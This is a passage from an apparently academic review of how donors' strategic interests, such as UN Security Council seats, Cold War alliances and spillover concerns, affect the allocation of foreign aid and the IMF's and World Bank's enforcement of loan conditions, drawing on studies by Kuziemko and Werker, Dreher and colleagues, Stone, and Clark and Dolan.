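### Neighbours, migrants and spillovers

Donors' priorities can change even when their aid does not become more selective. During the Cold War, Western governments supported Mobutu Sese Seko's regime in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, as an anticommunist partner. Aid from rich countries fell from $1.1 billion in 1988 to $152 million in 1992. Mobutu was still in power, so a change of ruler cannot explain the fall.

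In data on 23 donors and 156 recipients, countries received more aid between 1973 and 1988 if they bought or received arms from the donor, held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, or received American military assistance. Between 2002 and 2012, the effects of arms transfers and Council seats were no longer statistically significant, and the effect of military assistance was much smaller. In separate analyses of each donor, American military assistance predicts more aid from 12 of 16 donors in the earlier period and from only five in the later one.

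After 2001, donors favored populous countries and nearby countries more than they had before. Of the 13 donors with enough data on migration, nine gave more to the countries that sent them more migrants. One explanation is that donors wanted to protect themselves from disease, conflict and unwanted migration, which can spread from poor countries, especially nearby ones. On this view, the donor benefits only if the recipient develops, whereas a donor buying a UN vote benefits even if the money achieves nothing else.

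Together, these changes fit concern about spillovers fairly well, although regressions on aid totals cannot establish what officials intended. Other motives could produce the same pattern, since large, poor countries have more people in need and governments have always wanted influence over their neighbours. But a humanitarian donor would have no obvious reason to prefer nearby countries, and a desire for regional influence does not explain why proximity became more important after the Cold War.

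The war on terror did not bring back the earlier pattern, although some aid organisations had feared it would. Clist cites research which found that American aid to Iraq, Afghanistan, Jordan and the Palestinian territories rose substantially. A larger aid budget paid for most of the increase, with some cuts to aid for Israel, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Egypt, despite Egypt's importance to Washington.

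However, concern about spillovers is itself strategic. A neighbour whose collapse would send refugees across the border matters to the donor's security, whether or not it holds free elections. The older measures of strategic importance carried less weight after 2001, and a researcher who used only those would conclude too quickly that strategy had stopped mattering.

This newer kind of importance may also make conditions harder to enforce. After 2001, the quality of a country's government had no significant overall relationship with how much aid it received. Among countries near the donor, worse-governed ones received more aid, and the difference shrank with distance. If bad government makes a neighbour more dangerous, the donor has a reason to give it more aid as its government gets worse. Cutting aid after the neighbour breaches a condition could cause the problems the aid was meant to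 prevent.

### Donor interest and the cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the United States ended 83% of the projects of USAID, its main development agency, and stopped all development aid to some countries, including Senegal. Britain reduced its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. The Netherlands and Sweden had already made large cuts. In *Identifying Mutual Interests*, Heidland, Michael and colleagues (2025) describe these decisions as part of a wider demand that aid serve the donor's interests.

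They represent a donor's priorities with a weight, ω, that it places on its own citizens' welfare. In simplified form, a project's value to the donor government is

ω × (benefit to the donor country) + (1 − ω) × (benefit to the recipient country).

Suppose a donor government gives weight ω to its own country's benefit and 1 − ω to the recipient's. A rural clinic brings a benefit of 1 to the donor and 9 to the recipient, while a port brings 5 to each. The port is worth 5 to the government at any ω. The clinic is worth 6.6 when ω is 0.3 and 4.2 when ω is 0.6, so the government prefers the clinic until ω reaches 0.5 and the port above that. Heidland and colleagues think ω has risen in the main donor countries but remains well below 1, which would favour projects that benefit both sides.

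Researchers have found substantial evidence that some aid projects benefit both the donor and the recipient. Most studies suggest that aid increases the donor's exports, largely because donors often require recipients to buy from their companies. This requirement can raise recipients' costs, so donors sometimes gain at recipients' expense. The case for mutual benefit is stronger for aid that builds up trade and infrastructure, stabilizes countries after wars or improves health. It is especially strong for pandemic preparation, because containing an outbreak abroad protects the donor's own citizens.

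This is probably the best argument for letting strategic importance influence aid. A government that can show its voters a benefit may be able to sustain a larger aid budget, which also helps recipients. But the survey, which the Gates Foundation funded, takes the aid budget as given and does not compare the benefits of aid with those of domestic spending. It also measures what donors gain without showing that they choose recipients for that reason. Mutual benefit also raises S in the earlier test of credibility, because a donor that gains a great deal from a project loses more by stopping it when the recipient breaks a condition.

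The cuts could change the overall pattern of aid even if no government changes its priorities. In Clist's estimates, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden were the three donors whose amounts responded most clearly to poverty. If one donor gives 50 according to poverty and another gives 50 according to strategy, poverty-based aid is half of the total. A 40% cut by the first donor, the size implied by Britain's reduction from 0.5% to 0.3%, would lower that share to 37.5%. The American cuts would tend to raise it, since poverty had little effect on the amounts the United States gave. The net result depends on which aid each government kept, and Clist's estimates describe donors' behaviour before 2007.

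It will take time to settle this with regressions. Clist averages aid over five years to smooth out its large annual swings, and a five-year period that starts in 2025 will not end until 2029. The United States exempted military financing for Egypt and Israel from its aid pause, an early sign that strategic importance gave some protection. But military financing doesn't count as development aid, so most of these datasets would not record it.

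### What aid totals cannot show

Most of the studies here measure commitments, the sums that a donor formally agrees to provide. Researchers prefer them to disbursements, the sums the donor actually pays out, because commitments reflect the donor's decision more closely. But commitments don't show whether the donor later withheld money, which is a serious limitation for studying enforcement. If a donor commits $100 million and withholds $40 million after a rigged election, the recorded commitment is still $100 million. Disbursements would show the shortfall, but they would also fall if a road-building project ran late, and the total alone wouldn't show which had happened.

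A donor can also respond to bad government without changing the total amount of aid. After 2001, better-governed countries received more of their aid as budget support, which goes directly to the government, and as investment in infrastructure and production. Badly governed countries received a larger share as humanitarian relief. A donor that moves $50 million from a finance ministry to relief agencies penalizes the government but still spends the same amount in the country. Much of donors' apparent indifference to governance could therefore reflect a decision to work around bad governments. This is a defence of the donors, although a regime may still benefit when foreigners pay for services it would otherwise have to provide.

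Isopi and Mavrotas try to test for conditions more directly, using a model in which the donor cannot see how hard the recipient's elite works on a project. If the donor sets incentives that the recipient takes seriously, aid should go to countries with little corruption, good growth, civil liberties and successful past projects. If not, aid should depend more on the donor's interest in the elite. But a donor might choose the same countries because it prefers competent partners, without ever having threatened to withdraw money from any of them.

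A donor can also choose its recipients carefully and still be reluctant to stop paying them. The Nordic donors have some of the best records in these studies, yet many departments in Sweden's aid agency rushed to spend their budgets before the year ended.

Even the effect of colonial history on aid, one of the most consistent results in this research, may partly reflect the institutions that colonial rule left behind. According to a summary on PoliSciData, research attributes 75–100% of the effect to the greater value donors place on policy concessions from former colonies, which would support the theory that aid is payment for concessions. However, researchers can separate the two explanations only as well as they can measure institutions, and they may mistake the effect of institutional differences they miss for a donor's preference.

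The same problem affects every comparison between important and unimportant countries. More convincing evidence requires a change in a country's importance that is unrelated to how it is governed, such as a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

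## What happens to aid when a country's importance suddenly changes

A temporary seat on the UN Security Council briefly makes a country more important. Each year the General Assembly elects five new members to two-year terms, during which a country such as Benin or Nepal votes on sanctions and wars. It must then leave, because the UN Charter bars immediate re-election. Its poverty and the quality of its government usually change little in that time, so if its aid rises when it joins and falls when it leaves, the seat is the most likely cause. Economists call this a natural experiment because events outside a researcher's control have produced something close to a controlled trial.

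Temporary seats on the UN Security Council are not assigned at random. Regional groups nominate candidates, who then need two thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. African countries mostly take turns, while Asian and Latin American countries compete, and the larger ones tend to win. Between 1946 and 2001, Brazil served for 16 years and Paraguay for two. A country may also win a seat because its diplomacy is improving, which could bring in more aid even without the seat. Researchers therefore have to show that the seat itself increases aid.

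### American and UN aid to Council members

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received while on the Council with the aid it received in other years, controlling for worldwide year-to-year changes and regional trends. Their data on American aid cover economic and military assistance from 1946 to 2001, and their data on UN aid start in 1960.

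On average, a seat was associated with 59% more American aid and 8% more UN aid. The plausible range for the American figure runs from about zero to 157%, and the UN figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" divides years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the quietest years, temporary members of the council received essentially no extra American aid. In the most newsworthy years, they received nearly 170% more, along with 53% more UN aid. If improving diplomacy explained the increase, members should have gained in the quiet years too. Countries also can't time their terms to coincide with a crisis, because they begin campaigning for a seat years in advance. Angola and Cameroon, for example, could not have known that they would be members when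 the United States sought support for invading Iraq in 2003.

The timing also points to the seat. The percentages below compare aid around a Council term with the same country's aid in other years.

| Year | American aid | UN aid |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% | 0% |
| Year of election | +52% | +7% |
| First year on the Council | +55% | +10% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% | +19% |
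| First year after leaving | +22% | +13% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% | +4% |

Kuziemko and Werker also grouped the years because their estimates for single years are rough. American aid was about 73% above its usual level from the year of election to the end of the term, compared with about 5% above in the three years before and the three years after that period. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Greater attention to a country's needs during membership would not easily explain it, since donors would hardly forget those needs as soon as the term ended. UN aid fell back more slowly, partly because the UN data record disbursements and the American data record commitments.

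The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Kuziemko and Werker measured aid on a logarithmic scale, and because zero has no logarithm, they entered years without aid as $1. On this scale, a move from $1 to $1 million counts for about 20 times as much as a doubling from $10 million to $20 million, so a few countries that went from no aid to some aid can dominate the result. Dropping the years without aid reduced the estimated increase in important years from about 170% to 40%. The lower estimate may be too low because it leaves out countries whose seat first attracted American money. American aid averaged about $26 million per country per year, so the extra aid would be worth about $45 million on the higher estimate and $11 million on the lower one.

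With those years dropped, the results also show that members received about 41% less American aid than usual in quiet years, a statistically significant decrease. Vote buying explains why a seat might bring no extra aid in a quiet year, but not why it would reduce a country's aid.

Among the UN agencies, the effect was clearest at UNICEF, the children's agency, which gave members 63% more aid in important years. Every UNICEF executive director since 1947 had been American. The World Food Programme's aid showed no such pattern. This suggests the US government used an agency it could influence, though some of the UNICEF money may have been American contributions already earmarked for particular projects.

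The American data end in 2001, and the effect may have weakened since. In the data on 23 donors described in the previous section, Council seats no longer had a significant effect on aid between 2002 and 2012. But those data combine many donors, so they don't rule out a continuing effect on American aid.

### Whether the aid pays for votes

A single temporary member's vote rarely decides the outcome in the UN Security Council, because a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. One index of voting power gives each permanent member 19.6% of the total and each temporary member less than 0.2%. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008), in *Global Horse Trading*, suggest that powerful countries still pay for these votes because they want spares in case others defect, and because near-unanimity makes an action look legitimate. They cite evidence that Council support for a use of force can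 add as much as nine points to an American president's approval rating.

Council voting records from 1946 to 2015 provide more direct evidence. Countries allied with the United States received more American aid when they voted with it. Less closely allied countries that voted with it received loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank instead. Members that voted against the United States received neither. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War.

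The theory of aid as payment for concessions predicts this. The donor enforces a condition about a vote, but no aid agreement states it. But nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Governments also tend to know the likely result before they call a vote, and may never put forward a resolution they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution to authorise the invasion of Iraq, for example, never came to a vote.

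The Council studies estimate *b*, the effect of importance on the amount of aid, better than comparisons between allies and other countries can. But they don't estimate *g*, the term that would show whether donors are lenient towards important recipients. A donor could give every Council member an extra $10 million and still cut each one's aid by $5 million after a rigged election. Testing for leniency would require comparing how donors respond to the same breach by members and non-members.

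### Projects and loans from international lenders

The World Bank also favours Council members. In *Development aid and international politics*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members received more World Bank projects but no larger loans. A study of loan sizes alone would therefore have found no favouritism. The Bank's main shareholders may find it easier to get an extra project approved than to get staff to enlarge one that is already budgeted.

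Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a similar pattern at the IMF, which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. In data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, Council members were more likely to have an IMF programme, and there is some evidence that their programmes carried fewer conditions. The link held after controlling for economic and political factors and for fixed differences between countries and years.

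They also describe individual cases. Tanzania, independent since 1961, received its first IMF loan in 1975, the year it first joined the Council, and the conditions were notably weak. An IMF spokesman attributed the loans largely to the oil crisis, which had raised import costs for many poor countries. Zimbabwe borrowed 38 million Special Drawing Rights (the IMF's unit of account) in 1981 and 300 million in 1983, while it was on the Council. Such cases show how the exchange might work, but with so many countries and years, some loans would coincide with Council terms by chance, so the statistical results are better evidence of a general pattern.

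When a powerful government trades loans for votes through an international body, other shareholders bear most of the cost and the public is less likely to notice. But the government must persuade those shareholders to agree, so the method works less well when they disagree about the vote.

### The end of the Cold War

The collapse of the Soviet bloc changed the importance of many countries at once. Boschini and Olofsgård (2005), in *Foreign Aid*, used it to explain why aid from 17 Western donors fell in the 1990s. They measured the threat to donors by the military spending of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and, from 1990, of Russia alone. A smaller threat could have increased aid, because donors that spent less on defence would have more money left for aid. If aid rose and fell with the threat, that would suggest the security motive was stronger than this effect.

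Boschini and Olofsgård found that aid rose and fell with the military threat from the Eastern bloc in the 1970s and 1980s. In their analysis with the most controls, 10% more Eastern bloc military spending was associated with about 6% more aid in the same year. In the 1990s the relationship was practically zero. They conclude that aid fell because an important reason for giving it had disappeared. For Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which have a reputation for putting development first, the link was not statistically significant even during the Cold War. For the United States it was stronger than average, with 10% more Eastern bloc military spending associated with about 9% more aid.

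They found little sign that donors' budget deficits or new aid to Eastern Europe explained the fall. But the threat was the same for every donor in a given year, so the 306 observations in that version contain only about 18 distinct values of it. When they allowed for other shocks that all donors shared, the result was significant only at the 10% level. The effect of the end of the Cold War would be hard to distinguish from that of anything else that changed donors' attitudes around 1990.

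Aid budgets don't show which recipients lost money, so Boschini and Olofsgård also looked at how donors divided their aid. They counted a country as strategically important if it received American military aid in at least two years of a five-year period. These countries received more development aid than comparable countries in the 1970s and 1980s, but had no significant advantage in 1990–1994. Aid from Japan and Germany followed this pattern, but French aid favoured strategic countries more than before, which contradicts the hypothesis.

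They also conclude that strategic concerns mattered as much to the United States in the early 1990s as before, but their estimates are too imprecise to establish this. In the study's units, strategic countries had an advantage of 31 in American aid before 1990. The estimated change afterwards is −53, with a standard error of 42, so the advantage could have doubled or disappeared.

American military aid is also a flawed measure of importance. It is a reasonable sign of which countries mattered to the United States, but a poor one for France, which may have considered different countries important throughout.

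### The period after September 2001

The September 2001 attacks quickly made a different group of countries important to Washington. American terrorism-related assistance rose by about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2002, according to a study that Boschini and Olofsgård cite. They expected the war on terror, like the Cold War, to produce larger aid budgets that followed strategic interests more closely.

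The American aid budget grew, as the research Clist cites found, but the evidence that strategy came to matter more is mixed. In March 2002 President George W. Bush announced the Millennium Challenge Account, the selective fund that the Millennium Challenge Corporation now runs. That November his administration widened the pool to include middle-income countries, among them Jordan, Egypt and Russia. Some observers saw this as a return to strategic aid, but Egypt still fails the fund's scorecard.

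Evidence from the period after the September 11 attacks is weaker than evidence from Security Council membership, because countries join and leave the Council every year, while the attacks happened once and affected almost every donor. Some countries that became important also went to war, which increased their need for aid. A rise in aid to Afghanistan after 2001 could reflect either its strategic value or the cost of rebuilding it, and annual totals don't show how much of the rise was due to each.

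### Whether strategic aid achieves less

Donors who choose recipients for strategic reasons may fund worse projects or supervise them less carefully. But they may also want their allies to prosper, and the staff who carry out a project may do the same work whatever the reason for approving it.

Dreher, Klasen and colleagues (2010) tested this in *The Costs of Favoritism*, using the World Bank's ratings of more than 8,000 completed projects. The Bank's staff rate each project against its goals, and an independent group within the Bank audited the ratings of about 35% of the projects between 1975 and 2006. Staff rated 73% of both audited and unaudited projects satisfactory, which gives some reason to trust their judgements.

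On average, projects approved while a country was on the Security Council or the World Bank's board were no more likely than others to receive a poor rating. Projects in Security Council members did worse only when the country was already economically vulnerable, for example because it had a lot of short-term debt. A government in that position may accept any project that brings in money quickly. This result deserves less confidence than the overall one, though, because testing several subgroups makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance.

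The average may hide some failures because Dreher, Klasen and colleagues cannot tell which projects a country would have received anyway. Suppose a country that usually gets ten projects gets an eleventh because of its seat. If the usual projects fail 27% of the time and the extra one has a 50% chance of failing, the overall failure rate rises only to about 29%, which is hard to detect. The ratings also don't measure whether the country needed the project. A member might even negotiate easier goals, which would improve its ratings while it achieved less.

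*Geopolitics, Aid and Growth* (2014), by Dreher, Eichenauer and Gehring, finds that aid does less for economic growth when donors commit it during a country's term on the UN Security Council. The result also holds among African countries, whose membership is closest to random because they take turns. This is probably the best evidence that political motives reduce the benefits of aid.

However, growth data are noisy, and many things besides aid affect growth. In their 2024 review, Dreher and colleagues conclude that most credible studies find either a small positive effect of aid on growth or no robust effect. That leaves little room for political motives to make aid less effective, and a small error in the data could greatly change the results. Council membership might also affect growth in ways unrelated to aid, for example by changing how a government deals with its neighbours or its own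 opposition.

The findings on projects and growth can both be right. Suppose a donor pays for a clinic that the government would have built anyway. The clinic may open on time and receive a good rating while the government uses the money it saved to reward its supporters. That spending might affect growth without affecting the clinic's rating. The World Bank's procedures may also protect its projects from political pressure better than some governments' own aid programmes do.

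A donor that gave aid to win a vote may reasonably judge the aid by whether it got the vote, and the 2024 review finds good evidence that aid can buy political concessions. This is a reason to think the donor is competent, but not a reason to believe its claim that the money was for development.

The most direct evidence on conditions comes from *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (Dunning, 2004). Dunning reanalysed an earlier study which had found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997, and found that the effect was limited to the years after the Cold War. He argues that Western donors could not credibly threaten to abandon an undemocratic ally while they feared losing it to the Soviet Union. Once that fear had gone, African governments had more reason to believe the threats.

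A sudden loss of importance lowers S, the recipient's strategic value in the earlier test of credibility. If S falls from 80 to 40, it is below the break-even point of 45, so the donor would now punish the recipient, even if the donor cares no more about democracy than before.

But the end of the Cold War also cut off Soviet support for some African governments and encouraged opposition movements. Either could have produced more democracy even if Western threats were no more credible than before. Donors may also have moved aid towards countries that were already democratising. Dunning's result fits the theory that strategic importance weakens conditions, but it concerns changes in how countries were governed, not how often donors cut aid after a government broke its promises.

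## How the IMF and the World Bank enforce conditions on important borrowers

The IMF and the World Bank write down their conditions, and the IMF usually stops paying when a borrower misses an important one. Researchers can therefore count the conditions each country accepted and measure how long it waited for its money after missing one, which they cannot do from aid totals.

### How a conditional loan works

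A government that is short of foreign currency negotiates a programme with IMF staff and sets out its promises in a letter of intent, which goes to the IMF's Executive Board. The money comes in instalments, and the IMF reviews the government's progress about once a quarter. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of condition. *Prior actions* are changes that a government must make before it receives any money. *Performance criteria* are mostly numerical targets that it must meet to keep receiving instalments, such as a limit on the budget deficit. *Structural benchmarks* are reforms due by a certain date, such as privatising a company or passing a banking law. Missing a benchmark counts against the government, but IMF officials decide how much.

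IMF payments usually stop automatically when a government misses a performance criterion, without discussion by the Board. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) cites a survey by IMF researchers which found that 70% of programmes in the 1990s stopped at some point because the borrower had not complied. The Board must approve any resumption of lending, and it can waive a missed target or set an easier one.

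Members' voting power on the Board depends on how much capital they contribute. The United States has the largest share and an effective veto over major policies, but no formal power to set the terms of a particular loan. It hardly needs that power, because the Board usually accepts what the staff propose without a vote, and the staff know beforehand which countries the main shareholders want to help.

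The World Bank attaches conditions mainly to loans that support a government's general budget, which make up about a quarter of its lending. It paid out its structural adjustment loans, introduced in 1980, in instalments. Since 2005 it has mostly made a single payment after the borrower completes the agreed policy changes, called prior actions. According to *Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020), the Bank made this change partly to avoid problems with enforcement, and its staff now seldom ask for a waiver. In an emergency, they agree on actions that the government can complete quickly.

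Paying only after the reform makes the World Bank's threat to withhold money more credible, but it also moves leniency to the stage when conditions are set. If Bank staff ask an important borrower for very little, the borrower will meet every condition and the Bank's enforcement record will look perfect.

### How many conditions important borrowers receive

Dreher and Jensen (2007), in *Independent Actor or Agent?*, analysed 206 letters of intent that 38 countries sent to the IMF between 1997 and 2003. They found that the IMF set fewer conditions for governments that voted with the United States more often in the UN General Assembly, after controlling for economic circumstances and fixed differences between countries. This advantage was larger before elections, when other governments had to accept more conditions than usual.

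Voting with the United States had only a modest effect on the number of conditions. In the working-paper version, Dreher and Jensen estimate that a country that always voted with the United States would receive about three fewer conditions than one that never did, compared with an average of about 22 per programme. Real voting records differ much less than that. If the effect is proportional, a government that went from agreeing with the United States on 20% of votes to 50% could expect about one fewer condition.

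Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland found a larger effect using temporary seats on the UN Security Council to measure importance. They studied up to 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Programmes for Council members averaged 6.6 conditions per quarter, about 20% fewer than the 8.3 for other countries. After adding controls, they estimated the difference at about two and a half conditions, or 30%. The published version, *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), gives the same percentage.

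Council members receive more aid from other sources, so they might borrow less from the IMF and face fewer conditions for that reason. The difference remained after Dreher and colleagues added controls that included American aid and the size of IMF loans. Their model with the most controls implies 33–39% fewer conditions, but that range probably overstates the precision of the estimate, since they claim significance only at the 10% level across all their estimates. For the standard programmes that better-off countries use, the effect was no longer significant once they added controls. It was more robust for the cheaper loans that the IMF reserves for the poorest countries.

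The two studies disagree about which conditions the IMF relaxes. Dreher and Jensen found that voting affected the number of structural benchmarks but not the number of performance criteria. Dreher and colleagues found that Council members had fewer prior actions and performance criteria, with weaker evidence that they had fewer benchmarks. The difference matters because the IMF normally stops paying out a loan when a borrower misses a performance criterion, but may continue after a missed benchmark. Dreher and Jensen point out that nearly every programme includes the same few performance criteria, so allies might have had as many as other borrowers but with easier targets.

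A count of conditions also gives a limit on government borrowing the same weight as a minor administrative change, such as the IMF's requirement that one government introduce version 1.16f of a customs computer system. Dropping minor conditions like that could improve a programme, and many people have wanted lenders to set fewer conditions. In 1999 the US Congress threatened to block an increase in the IMF's resources unless the IMF reduced the number and stringency of its conditions. In 2012 World Bank staff concluded that they should cut the usual number per loan from 10 or 11 to 7 or 8.

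The IMF probably spared Council members some important conditions as well as trivial ones. Members' performance criteria covered about 20% fewer policy areas than those of other countries. The reduction in conditions was concentrated in debt repayment, the balance of payments, credit to the government and domestic prices. These are central concerns for a lender that wants a country to recover from a currency crisis, so better-chosen conditions are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some evidence does suggest that the IMF dropped only trivial conditions, since members' programmes as a whole covered an average of 9.3 policy areas, compared with 10.2 for other programmes, and the difference is not statistically significant.

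### Kenya and Zimbabwe

Critics of conditional lending often say that Kenya sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank several times, a story usually credited to the economist Paul Collier. If the story is accurate, the Bank paid again for a promise that Kenya had already broken. Kenya's strategic importance may not have been the reason, since the ordinary pressure to lend within such agencies could produce the same result.

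The IMF set Kenya fewer conditions in the programme that overlapped with its term on the UN Security Council. That programme ran from March 1996 to March 1999. Kenya won its Council seat in October 1996 and served in 1997 and 1998. The programme averaged two conditions per quarter, among the 20 lowest averages in the data that Dreher and colleagues used. Kenya's programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003, when it was not on the Council, averaged 4.75, 3.75 and 5.25. While on the Council, Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions, and those three countries split on the other one.

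However, the IMF programme began seven months before Kenya won the seat, and the IMF had already settled the only two prior actions. The seat could have affected conditions that the IMF added or left out at later reviews. It could have affected the original terms only if the main shareholders expected Kenya to win, which is possible because African countries mostly take turns holding the seat. Kenya's voting record is also weaker evidence of a bargain than it looks. According to Dreher and colleagues, even China abstained on only six of the 126 resolutions, so voting with the United States was normal.

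The timing fits better in Zimbabwe's case. In 1992 the country was negotiating with the IMF while serving on the Security Council, and the United States wanted its support for two resolutions on Iraq. Washington reportedly threatened Zimbabwe with additional IMF conditions if it refused. Zimbabwe voted for the first resolution in August, received its first IMF instalment in September and voted for the second resolution in October. In April 1991, when it was not negotiating with the IMF, it had voted against an American-backed resolution on Iraq's repression of the Kurds.

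Zimbabwe's IMF programme had an ordinary number of conditions per quarter but only two prior actions, compared with an average of about eight. The prior actions were the conditions that Zimbabwe had to meet around the time of the votes. John Bolton, then the State Department official responsible for international organisations, later confirmed that the United States had applied political pressure over important resolutions but did not recall using the IMF to do it. Only one country abstained on each of the two resolutions and none voted against, so Zimbabwe might have supported them without any pressure.

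### How long a suspension lasts

Researchers have offered two explanations for weak enforcement by the IMF, with opposite implications for important borrowers. Roland Vaubel argued that the IMF likes to lend because lending justifies its budget, so its shareholders would have to make it enforce conditions. They would watch most closely where they had most at stake, and important borrowers should therefore face the strictest treatment. Stone argued that the shareholders themselves interfere to protect their friends, so the IMF should be most lenient with important borrowers.

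To find out which was right, Stone used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. He measured how long each country had to wait after a suspension before it could borrow from the IMF again. His statistical model estimates how a country's characteristics change the chance that a suspension still in force will end in a given month.

Stone found that countries with more American aid returned to good standing sooner. His best estimate is that suspensions lasted almost 24 months for the countries with the least American aid and less than six months for those with the most. Egypt received the most, and Stone writes that it won "virtual immunity" from IMF conditions in the early 1990s because of its role in Middle Eastern politics. The fourfold difference is therefore between extreme cases, and an increase of one standard deviation in American aid shortened a suspension by between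 less than one month and three and a half months.

French and British aid had no such effect, but institutional ties to the two countries did. Membership of the CFA franc zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees, shortened suspensions by almost 17 months (at least six, with 95% confidence). Commonwealth membership shortened them by about a year (plausible range two weeks to two years). Countries that usually voted with France at the UN also had shorter suspensions. France had troops and commitments across the region and needed African governments' cooperation more than Britain or the United States did.

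Economic performance explained little about suspensions. A sharp fall in a central bank's foreign reserves made a suspension more likely, as the IMF's rules would suggest, but had no significant effect on its length once Stone controlled for short-term debt. Inflation and domestic credit predicted neither the likelihood nor the length of a suspension. Stone concludes that the IMF uses technical criteria to decide when to suspend a programme, but that politics determines when it resumes.

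Stone's conclusion depends on whether his variables capture what the IMF considered. A suspension can end because the Board relaxes the conditions or because the government corrects its policies, and friends of the United States might have corrected theirs faster. Stone controlled for economic policy, but his controls explain too little to rule this out. He replies that he used the same data as the IMF's staff, and that reserves are among the most common performance criteria. Ties to three different patrons shortened suspensions, which also makes it less likely that faster reform explains all of the results.

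Stone also found that well-connected countries had more suspensions because they broke their conditions more often. Counting suspensions alone would therefore make the IMF look toughest on its main shareholders' friends. By the earlier model of compliance, these countries had less reason to comply because they expected a mild penalty.

A lender can enforce a condition that is not in any loan agreement. Pakistan, for example, lost access to IMF money after testing a nuclear weapon and regained it in 2001 after agreeing to help the United States against the Taliban, though its economic management was poor throughout.

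The best defence of such leniency is that cutting off an allied government might bring it down. Stone tested this and found no evidence that countries in good standing with the IMF had fewer coup attempts. However, cabinet governments in good standing lasted longer, by at least four months and probably by more than a year. These results give a patron some reason to get an ally's loans restored if it wants to keep a particular government in office, but little reason if it fears a violent collapse. Part of the link with cabinet survival may exist because more stable governments find it easier to meet the IMF's conditions.

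If Stone is right, the remedy is to make the IMF more independent of its shareholders, which is close to the earlier idea of delegating to a stricter agent. Vaubel's view implies instead that shareholders should supervise the IMF more closely and give it less discretion. Stone's results support greater independence, at least for Africa in the 1990s, but the governments that would have to grant it benefit from interfering.

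### When the lender releases the next instalment

Lenders can also pay an instalment when the borrower has not met the conditions, without suspending the programme. Stone cites African case studies in which the IMF tended to do this. Clark and Dolan cite *Aid and Power*, Mosley, Harrigan and Toye's study of the World Bank's adjustment lending in the 1980s, among works that blame poor results on lax enforcement or incomplete implementation.

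In a 2009 study of World Bank adjustment loans, which Clark and Dolan summarise, Christopher Kilby found that payments depended less on macroeconomic performance when the borrower was a friend of the United States. If a friendly government let inflation rise to 30% and still received its next instalment, for example, the Bank may have ignored an inflation target, or it may never have set one. Only the first is a failure of enforcement, and Kilby's result doesn't distinguish between them.

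Later research found political effects in less visible parts of the process. The World Bank prepared projects faster for geopolitically important countries, and it paid out loans faster before elections in countries aligned with the United States. Kilby and Katharina Michaelowa found a political bias in the Bank's ratings of its projects. This bias weakens the previous section's reassuring finding that projects approved during a country's Council term were no more likely than others to receive a poor rating. However, Clark and Dolan cite a study by Rabia Malik and Stone that did not find geopolitical influence at the Bank.

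### Staff who anticipate what Washington wants

Clark and Dolan analysed 595 of the World Bank's newer loans, which have no later instalments to withhold, from 2005 to 2018. They compared each country with itself over time. When a country voted less closely with the United States than usual on important UN resolutions, the Bank required more prior actions, which are conditions a borrower must meet before a loan is approved. Moving from the closest to the most distant voting position was associated with about 30% more conditions, covering about 60% more policy areas. Moving one standard deviation further from the United States was associated with only 5% more conditions, or less than half a condition on a typical loan.

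The conditions also differed in wording. Those for countries friendly to the United States often used words such as "published" and "management", while those for less friendly countries used "law" and "budget". A government can publish a plan more easily than it can change its budget, so the number of conditions may understate the difference in treatment.

The result for the number of conditions is fragile. Clark and Dolan had to estimate many missing values in their economic data. When they instead dropped the incomplete cases, which made up over 40% of the observations, the effect on the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they allowed for differences between individual years. The effect on the number of policy areas remained significant in both tests.

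A seat on the Security Council made no significant difference to the number of conditions on a country's World Bank loans. The plausible range runs from about 10% fewer conditions to 6% more, which rules out a reduction as large as the 30% that Council members received at the IMF. Clark and Dolan infer that governments were not trading votes for easier World Bank loans. The Bank's conditions were also less painful than the IMF's, so borrowers had less reason to use up political favours on them. A former American representative at both institutions remembered ambassadors contacting him about IMF agreements, but no country asking for easier conditions at the Bank.

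Clark and Dolan propose that the Bank's staff favoured America's friends without being told to. Staff knew that the Bank depended on American money, since donors replenish its fund for the poorest countries every three years. Congress receives an annual briefing on how countries vote at the UN. Staff may also simply have shared American views of which governments were responsible. About a quarter of them were US citizens between 2006 and 2015, and the next largest nationality made up 6%. The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed thought staff might hurry a loan for a preferred borrower and ask for fewer reforms in the process.

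This explanation fits the absence of any known American requests, but the evidence for it is indirect. The interviewees were surprised by the main finding and struggled to explain it, which Clark and Dolan interpret as a sign of unconscious bias. But officials would be just as surprised if there were no bias. Another possible explanation is that countries that move closer to the United States at the UN also elect governments whose economic policies need less correction. Clark and Dolan tested for this using a measure of governments' economic beliefs, and UN voting still mattered. But the measure ended before their data began, so they could use only each country's average, not changes over time.

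If staff do anticipate what their largest shareholder wants, formal independence will not remove the favouritism that Stone described, because the shareholder does not need to interfere to get its way. Publishing each loan's conditions, as the World Bank now does, would help more, because outsiders can then compare what the Bank asked of similar countries. Clark and Dolan's analysis depends on those records.

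### Whether enforcement changes what governments do

Strict enforcement may save a lender money without producing much reform. David Dollar and Jakob Svensson argued in 2000 that domestic politics, rather than the lender's effort, explained whether a country's reform programme succeeded. On this view, Kenya would have kept its agricultural policy or changed it for its own reasons, however carefully the World Bank drafted the loan.

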